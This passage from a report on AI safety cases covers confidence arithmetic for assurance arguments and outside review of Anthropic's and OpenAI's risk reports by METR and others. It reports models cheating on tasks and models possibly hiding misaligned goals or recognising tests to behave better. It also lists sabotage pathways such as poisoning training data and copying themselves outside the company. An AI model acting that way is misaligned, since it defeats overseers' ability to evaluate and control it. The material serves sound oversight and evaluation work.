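If the auditor accepted the developer's view of elicitation, the auditor's product would rise from 0.50 to 0.68. Accepting the developer's view of the proxy tasks would raise it only to 0.59. The parties should therefore probably work on elicitation first, unless testing it would be much more expensive. They have no reason to mark the answers again, although that would be easiest.

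### Choosing the next test

Before running another test, the parties should find out why their figures differ. Each party's confidence after seeing the evidence depends partly on its confidence beforehand. Suppose the developer was 90% confident in the elicitation before reading the report and the auditor only 40%, and the report raised the developer's confidence by 5 points and the auditor's by 30. They disagree mainly about what to expect from an evaluation team before seeing its work, so looking at the team's record on earlier models might help more than another round of fine-tuning.

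If they do want another test, Barrett and colleagues give a formula from Assurance 2.0 for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece adds most if it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim is true.

Suppose an outside team spends a month trying to raise the model's score. Both parties agree that the team has a 95% chance of failing if the original elicitation was thorough, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The auditor, whose confidence that it was thorough is 0.70, expects failure with probability 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30, or about 0.76. If the team does fail, the auditor's confidence in the elicitation rises to 0.88 and the developer's to 0.98. The products of their probabilities become 0.63 for the auditor and 0.83 for the developer, and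 the gap shrinks by about a third.

If the outside team succeeds, the auditor's confidence in the elicitation falls to 0.14 and the developer's to 0.58. The products of their confidences would then be 0.10 and 0.49, further apart than before the test. But neither could rely on the argument any more, so they would agree about the decision.

Barrett and colleagues also propose a way for a developer to rank defeaters. It should start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument. It ranks the rest with a score:

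(weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater holds, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted it, and effort is a judgement between 0 and 1. The paper compares two defeaters to the seven-day claim. The first is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, with a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The second is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure, and its corresponding values are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8. With all weights equal to 1, their scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the developer should look into undetected attacks first.

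The formula adds probability to impact, but the impacts here are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, so they hardly affect the score. The worry about undetected attacks would score 1.25 and still come first even if refuting it made no difference to the case. The paper warns that the weights matter a lot and recommends trying different ones. Multiplying probability by impact would avoid the problem, because a defeater that made no difference would then score 0.

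### What the totals leave out

The auditor's 0.50 is the probability that all five leaf claims are true. It doesn't mean the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. If the proxy tasks were a poor guide to real attacks, the argument would fail, but the model might still be harmless. Assurance 2.0 therefore usually marks a claim that has lost its support as "unsupported", and marks it "false" only when somebody establishes its exact opposite.

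Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that takes account of both possibilities. If P is confidence in the argument, the overall risk is:

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk without the argument)

Let the risk be the probability that the model poses an unacceptable cyber danger, and assume it is zero if the argument is right. Suppose the auditor has 0.50 confidence in the argument and, thinking that most models of this size are harmless, would put the risk at 20% without it. The auditor's overall risk estimate is then 10%. Suppose the developer has 0.81 confidence in the argument, but thinks that a model this good at coding would otherwise have a 60% chance of being dangerous. Its overall estimate is then about 11%. Comparing only their confidence in the argument would wrongly suggest that the developer sees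 less risk than the auditor.

Equal totals can be just as misleading. Suppose a second auditor differs from the first only in being 70% confident in the proxy tasks and 80% confident in the elicitation. Both totals are 0.50, but the first auditor would start by trying to improve the elicitation and the second by replacing the tasks. For a similar reason, the summary that Barrett and colleagues sketch for executives shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement separately from the confidence figure.

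The totals also depend on how finely the argument is divided. If the developer replaced the single elicitation claim with the template's separate claims about effort and sandbagging (C8.1 and C8.2) and gave each 0.95, its total would fall from 0.81 to 0.77, even though nobody had learned anything new. More thorough cases therefore tend to get lower totals. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the results by hand to compensate, but this makes the figures harder to reproduce. Two parties who want to compare totals need to use the same list of claims.

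Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They now choose a rule according to why an argument has several parts. If two methods independently check for the same fault, confidence should go up when both find nothing, so they multiply the doubts. If each part covers a different hazard, they take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the concern. In one of their examples, confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 produce totals from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule.

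Multiplying the confidence figures still suits the five leaf claims above, because the argument fails if any one of them fails. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about the seven-day claim, where each step depends on the one before. The product is exact in that case if each figure is the confidence in a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. A developer and an auditor could do the same by stating how confident they are in the proxy tasks assuming that the list of risk models is complete, and so on for the remaining claims.

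### Tests of the quantification methods

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used related theories that separate disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages. For each method, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the example its inventors had published, then changed the inputs to see whether the result still made sense.

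They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. The other three did not meaningfully pass the test: for two, the papers contained no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was not a suitable basis for a counterexample.

In one example, the claim that a system was safe depended on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 89% to 86%. In another, an argument had around 20 parts, and strong evidence for all but one hid that the remaining part had almost none. In a third, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% averaged 72.5%, but dividing the stronger claim into ten parts at 95% each raised the average to 90.9%.

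Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. It multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so a figure of 0.01% would reduce the total to almost zero. They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, and reviewers would have rejected an argument with one hopeless part. They call the example about averages contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural places and a tenth of a test campaign would earn less confidence than the whole.

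The first two replies are convincing, but the third is weaker for frontier AI. A developer could treat attacks on infrastructure as one risk model or as ten, and neither choice is obviously more natural. Weighting the claims would keep the average at 72.5%, since the ten parts would share the weight of the original claim. But somebody would then have to decide how much of the danger comes from each kind of attack, and the parties may disagree about that too.

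Checking soundness first also makes disputes harder to measure. An auditor who is only 70% confident in the elicitation might well refuse to call the argument sound, and under Assurance 2.0 nobody would then calculate a total. The comparison between the developer and the auditor breaks this rule. That seems acceptable if they use the figures only to find where they disagree, and don't use 0.50 or 0.81 to decide whether to release the model.

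Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors of these methods usually showed that they gave a plausible answer in one example, and almost never tested them. The replies do not address this. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The other assessment was a survey of 21 safety experts, in which 13 agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. The experts had watched a presentation about the method, so the survey measured whether it sounded convincing. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service.

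Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues report that Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that a single number could capture what a piece of evidence shows. The one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

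Advocates of these numbers mostly make modest claims for them. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, recommends using doubt figures to track the weak and strong parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make overall decisions. Comparing a developer's figures with an auditor's requires little more than that. If both sets of figures are too high by a similar proportion, the ratios between them stay the same, and elicitation still accounts for most of the gap. The comparison fails if the two people mean different things by the same number. The students' answers suggest that even one person's scale can shift between sittings, so a difference of a few points on a single claim may not be a disagreement.

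## Publishing reviews and recording what stays disputed

A developer and an auditor may know exactly which claims they dispute, but others can use that knowledge only if the developer or auditor publishes it. The most detailed public examples come from Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models, which outside reviewers have assessed publicly claim by claim, including the claims they doubted.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

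Sabotage risk, as Anthropic defines it, is the risk that a model acting on its own and against its developer's intentions contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In a pilot report finished in October, Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4. Three general claims support the conclusion:

- Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
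- Claim 2: On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- Claim 3: It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims, along with evidence about monitoring and security, to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company.

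Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that the team had planned to give three largely independent reasons for safety: the model could not commit sabotage, did not want to, and would not get away with it. None was strong enough by itself. Models without monitoring could already do frightening things, rare lapses in behaviour were hard to rule out, and no company had all the monitoring infrastructure that the third reason required. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each pathway.

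Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set no threshold for the top claim in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that the risk is "very low but not negligible". They say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. They also could not agree on a probability. A reviewer who endorses the claim may therefore have a different probability in mind from Anthropic's, and has not said that the risk is acceptable.

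Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the report. The Anthropic team checked the facts and analysed many of the results itself. According to Bowman, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR saw an unredacted version and could question staff.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts Claim 1, mostly accepts Claims 2 and 3, and agrees that each of the nine pathways adds little risk. It lists three "significant" issues, meaning that they create real uncertainty about a claim without changing METR's view of the main conclusion:

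- Opus 4 might hide bad aims without writing anything down about them, because hiding them could be a habit it learned in training and not a plan it has to think through.
- The model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed, and behave better in them.
- For some pathways, including data poisoning, Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the sabotage.

The first two are objections to inferences. METR disputed how much Anthropic's tests could have revealed, not what Anthropic saw in them. The third is a request for missing information, which Anthropic could have answered by writing down its reasoning.

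### What the first review changed

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so readers cannot tell from these totals how many Anthropic resolved.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that training had not punished the model for writing down bad intentions, since a model trained that way may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report and says it has moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

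The first answer was apparently an honest mistake, but a reviewer that accepted it without checking would have relied on a false assurance. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. This is very little checking for a long list of assumptions, but it is more than readers usually get.

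### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy required such a report, so the first one was a pilot. Anthropic wrote the next, on Claude Opus 4.6, as part of complying with the policy. It sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. The new report reached the same conclusion as the pilot, but with four general claims and eight pathways instead of nine. It omitted leaks of the company's own secrets, which the pilot had described as the least well mitigated pathway. The pilot had also said that this pathway was likely to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the others, which may be why Anthropic dropped it.

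METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and a second METR review with the same title covers the March version. The table compares their verdicts.

| Anthropic's claim | February draft | March version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
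| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Agree | Agree |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR's agreement with Claim 2 is less reassuring than it seems. Claim 2 is only that a set of tests found nothing, and how much that result matters depends on Claim 3, which METR doubts.

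METR gave two main reasons for its doubt. First, Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise these scenarios as artificial, and wanted to know how often this happened and whether it changed their behaviour. Second, METR had seen misbehaviour the assessment missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison was rough because it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

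METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a staff survey, in which 0 of 16 people thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. The reported figure is accurate but leaves out those first answers. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five. It rated this a minor issue, and could not tell how much any pressure had mattered without a fuller description of the follow-up.

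After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. One of the two significant issues removed was that the argument for Claim 1 covered little besides reinforcement learning as a source of bad goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. All three significant issues under Claim 3 remained.

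METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the review of the February draft, because it covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the second review, readers would not know that the case for Claim 1 had been weaker three weeks earlier, or that it improved because someone outside the company objected.

### Issues settled in private

METR marks some issues as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused requests for help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR complained that nobody had explained the change, Anthropic explained it privately, and METR withdrew the complaint. Because the explanation was private, readers cannot judge whether METR was right to accept it.

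Another exchange ended better, because the public could eventually see the answer as well as know that there was one. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but reported that the result meant little because it had not got the model to try properly. METR wanted the score published anyway. Anthropic first confirmed privately that the score was low, then added information to the March version, and METR deleted the issue.

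A developer's private answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that its test of secret side tasks had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at these tasks than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

### The same conclusion by another route

METR was uncertain about Claim 3 but agreed with the overall conclusion, so it must have had other grounds. One was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities, and METR says it would have been less confident otherwise. It also drew on its own measurements of the model. In the 2025 review, it relied partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

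Anthropic had left most post-release evidence out of the pilot because it wanted an analysis that would also fit later models. The two organisations therefore agreed about the risk for partly different reasons. The internal team's agreement is less independent because the team worked for the same company as the people who wrote the report and had the same information.

Agreement by a second route is useful because a flaw in one argument may not affect the other, but METR's route has limits. Weeks of use without incident after release are weak evidence about a model that would wait for a rare opportunity, and they come too late to inform the release decision. A model used only internally provides no such evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the August 2026 report covers two models that Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely. One of them is somewhat more capable than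 Claude Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Reviewers of that model's safety case will have to rely more on tests like those METR doubted. He also lists grading pressure on the models' written reasoning among the report's topics, so the problem that METR's questions exposed in 2025 had not gone away.

### OpenAI's list of adopted and rejected advice

OpenAI has tried a simpler kind of record. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, OpenAI retrained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained copies did not reach the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework.

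Repeating this retraining would have been expensive, so OpenAI instead asked three outside reviewers to assess its methods: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and an individual expert, Daniel Kang. In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing laboratory procedures and a new test whose questions were not available online. The card also lists the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected.

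| Rejected recommendation | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts throughout the tests and keep the best | OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from the thresholds because it covers real work imperfectly | No other test gave the same warning signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
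| Measure how well an open model could fill in where closed models refuse to answer | With one exception, closed models did not refuse the harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little about real misuse |

Both reasons are substantive enough for a reader to disagree with. The first is a prediction that a full rerun could have tested. The second is harder to dispute, because an imperfect test may be better than none. The card gives no reasons for rejecting the other eight items, which reviewers had not called urgent.

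METR's account of its review is hard to reconcile with the list. METR (2025) says that it made 17 recommendations and that OpenAI reported adopting nine, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. METR called six of its recommendations urgent. If it made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made five, so at most 11 could be urgent, not 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or classified their urgency differently. Numbering each recommendation when it arrived would have avoided the confusion.

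The two organisations also disagree about whether OpenAI has fully addressed METR's urgent request for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented because it clarified the criteria in its paper, but METR counts it as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it decides by "a holistic process", and later that it also has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance. It did not share these thresholds, so outsiders can check the model's scores but cannot tell how high they would have had to be for the model to count as High.

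A list of responses to recommendations also leaves out whatever the reviewers were not allowed to recommend. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, could be carried out within 14 business days, and proposed either additional tests or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Terms of publication

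A public record of disputes is only as complete as the reviewer's freedom to publish it. METR's terms have varied considerably.

| Review | Developer's rights | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss methods, October 2025 | Review and approval | METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication, which METR understood to be for confidential details only | None |
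| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue so that it revealed less about changes in training |
| METR's industry-level report, 2026 | No right of approval | Not applicable |

METR says that none of these edits changed its conclusions. However, the edit to the gpt-oss review removed a comparison about OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent matter still in dispute. OpenAI considered the contents of its drafts confidential. Readers know that METR commented on how the text on thresholds changed, but not what it said.

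Anthropic never used its veto, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR still wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not block it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, but adds that the pilot behind it "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The summer 2026 pilot by METR and Redwood Research was a step back in one respect, because the reviewers could not independently disclose what had been redacted.

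Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in its own reports. METR considers how much the company removed, whether its stated reason is accurate, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, and whether the missing text matters to any point that METR disputes. Readers can then learn what kind of claim depends on text they cannot see. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It accepted all five on balance but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. For the pilot, METR asked for a summary of redacted details about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added some information about what it had shared.

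### A dispute record with one entry

A dispute record lists unresolved disagreements, ties each to a claim, and gives both sides' reasons and what would settle it. None of these documents quite does this. METR's reviews tie each issue to a claim and rate its severity, but often lack Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's list includes OpenAI's replies but not the reviewers' response to them. A usable entry would put both sides' reasons in one place.

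The entry below is for Claim 3 of the Opus 4.6 report. The positions and reasons come from METR's reviews and the passages they quote from Anthropic's report. The last four rows are suggestions, because neither organisation has published anything equivalent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and version | Claim 3, in the version of 3 March 2026: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment |
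| Kind of dispute | Proxy: whether behaviour in artificial scenarios is a guide to behaviour elsewhere |
| Developer's position | True. The scenarios change with every run, testers can adapt them to surprising behaviour, and small honeypot studies found nothing concerning |
| Assessor's position | Uncertain. The model may recognise the scenarios as artificial, and the assessment missed some misbehaviour, such as cheating |
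| Evidence outsiders cannot see | Redacted passages, which METR says did not have a large influence on its conclusions, and private answers, which led it to drop or downgrade several issues |
| Effect on the top claim | None for METR, which relies partly on weeks of public use. Its agreement on Pathways 1, 4 and 8 is weaker as a result |
| Changes so far | Anthropic revised the report, but all three significant issues remain |
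| What would settle it | A count of how often the model recognises a test, and a comparison of its behaviour when it does and when it does not |
| Status | Open |
| Person who decides | A named executive who did not write the report |
| When to look again | Before any model with greater independence or weaker monitoring relies on the same claim |

The row on what would settle the dispute is the most important and the hardest to fill in. METR recommended studying how far the model recognises tests, but did not say which result would change its assessment. METR and Anthropic should agree on this before anyone runs the experiment. They might decide that METR will move from "uncertain" to "mostly agree" if the model behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test, and that Anthropic will withdraw the claim if the model behaves clearly worse when it suspects nothing.

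Even that experiment could leave some doubt, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the researchers would then put some runs in the wrong group. METR also recommended using fine-tuning to find out how well the model can disguise bad reasoning, which would address part of this problem. If both studies were reassuring and METR still had doubts, the parties could call the remaining disagreement residual, provided that the named executive accepted it.

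METR lists dozens of objections across its two reports on Anthropic's models but does not think any of them overturns the conclusion. A reader who counted the objections without reading the row on effects might assume that METR considers the models dangerous.

### Who decides while a dispute remains

So far, the developer decides when to release a model, even if outside review is unfinished. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the report on its risks followed in October, after about six months of work. METR was still reviewing the safety case for Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's public release. A reviewer who found a critical flaw could have embarrassed Anthropic and might have persuaded it to withdraw the model, but could not have delayed the release.

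Bowman and colleagues admit they could have resolved some disagreements with more time and discussion. They chose to publish without waiting for consensus, and listed some of the reviewers' points in an appendix. This was sensible for a pilot, since a developer that promised to wait for agreement would let any reviewer delay publication indefinitely. Publishing without consensus is harder to defend when the developer also uses the disputed claim to justify a release.

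A developer could avoid both problems by deciding in advance what an open dispute prevents it from doing. Suppose that Anthropic could not rely on any claim with the status "open". It would then have to defend its claims about Pathways 1 (deliberately poor safety research), 4 (poisoned training data) and 8 (sabotage of government decisions) without the alignment assessment. For data poisoning, it might cite its monitoring and code reviews, and METR could judge whether these were enough. If they were not, Anthropic could still keep the model away from training data until the dispute was resolved. METR could not veto the release, but its objection would require Anthropic to find other evidence or restrict how the model is used.

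Somebody must still accept any remaining doubt. In OpenAI's case, the reviewers' recommendations went to the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise, whereas the September 2026 guidelines for training runs let a single senior manager veto a run. The person who approves a release despite an open dispute should sign the dispute's entry and give a reason, so that people can later tell a considered judgement from an oversight. Managers should be able to add a dissent to the same entry.

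Legal duties may eventually bring some of these decisions before a regulator. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies its process for the gravest risks to released models. The process covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Much of the argument over sabotage concerns internal use, so a company could have a serious unresolved dispute about a model that its legal process only partly covers.

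### When new evidence reopens a claim

A record that nobody revisits will go out of date, because each new model differs from the one the parties argued about. To help with this, Anthropic lists in the pilot report, for each claim the argument depends on, an example of something that would call that claim into doubt unless further investigation showed otherwise. The table gives five of these examples.

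| The argument depends on this | A finding that would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| The alignment audit can detect dangerous goals in models as capable as Opus 4 | A study shows that such a model can get past every method in the audit and still carry out one of the pathways |
| Tests would reveal a skill at deception | A new method cuts the model's failure rate on a sabotage test to less than half that of Opus 4 |
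| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one the report covers |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where one of the pathways applies |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot or does not stop it |

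Anthropic immediately used the list to decide that the report covered Opus 4.1, and METR agreed after seeing redacted details of how the models differed. Anthropic also decided that the report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Both had shown signs of recognising tests, which Anthropic called a warning that future models might be able to subvert its assessments.

Conditions like these are most useful when they contain a number, as three of the five do, because a count of reinforcement learning episodes is harder to dispute than whether information is "credible". But only the developer has these numbers. An outsider would not know that a new model had passed the limit of five times, or that only 20 people could see what it was doing. Each condition therefore needs a named person inside the company who must report when it occurs, and an assessor with enough access to check.

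Outsiders are better placed to notice some of the other triggers. Any researcher could publish a way to evade the audit, and METR's finding that Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks came from work outside the review. New evidence can also favour the developer. If a later study showed that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, Anthropic should be able to reopen the entry for Claim 3 and ask METR for a new verdict.

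A developer can also weaken a case by quietly shortening the list of conditions. The condition about other AI developers was in the pilot but not in the report on Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, because the argument that Claude is unlikely to sabotage research at another company would be much weaker if that company used Claude widely. The March version still lacked it. If another major developer had adopted Claude the following month, the report would not have required Anthropic to revisit that argument.
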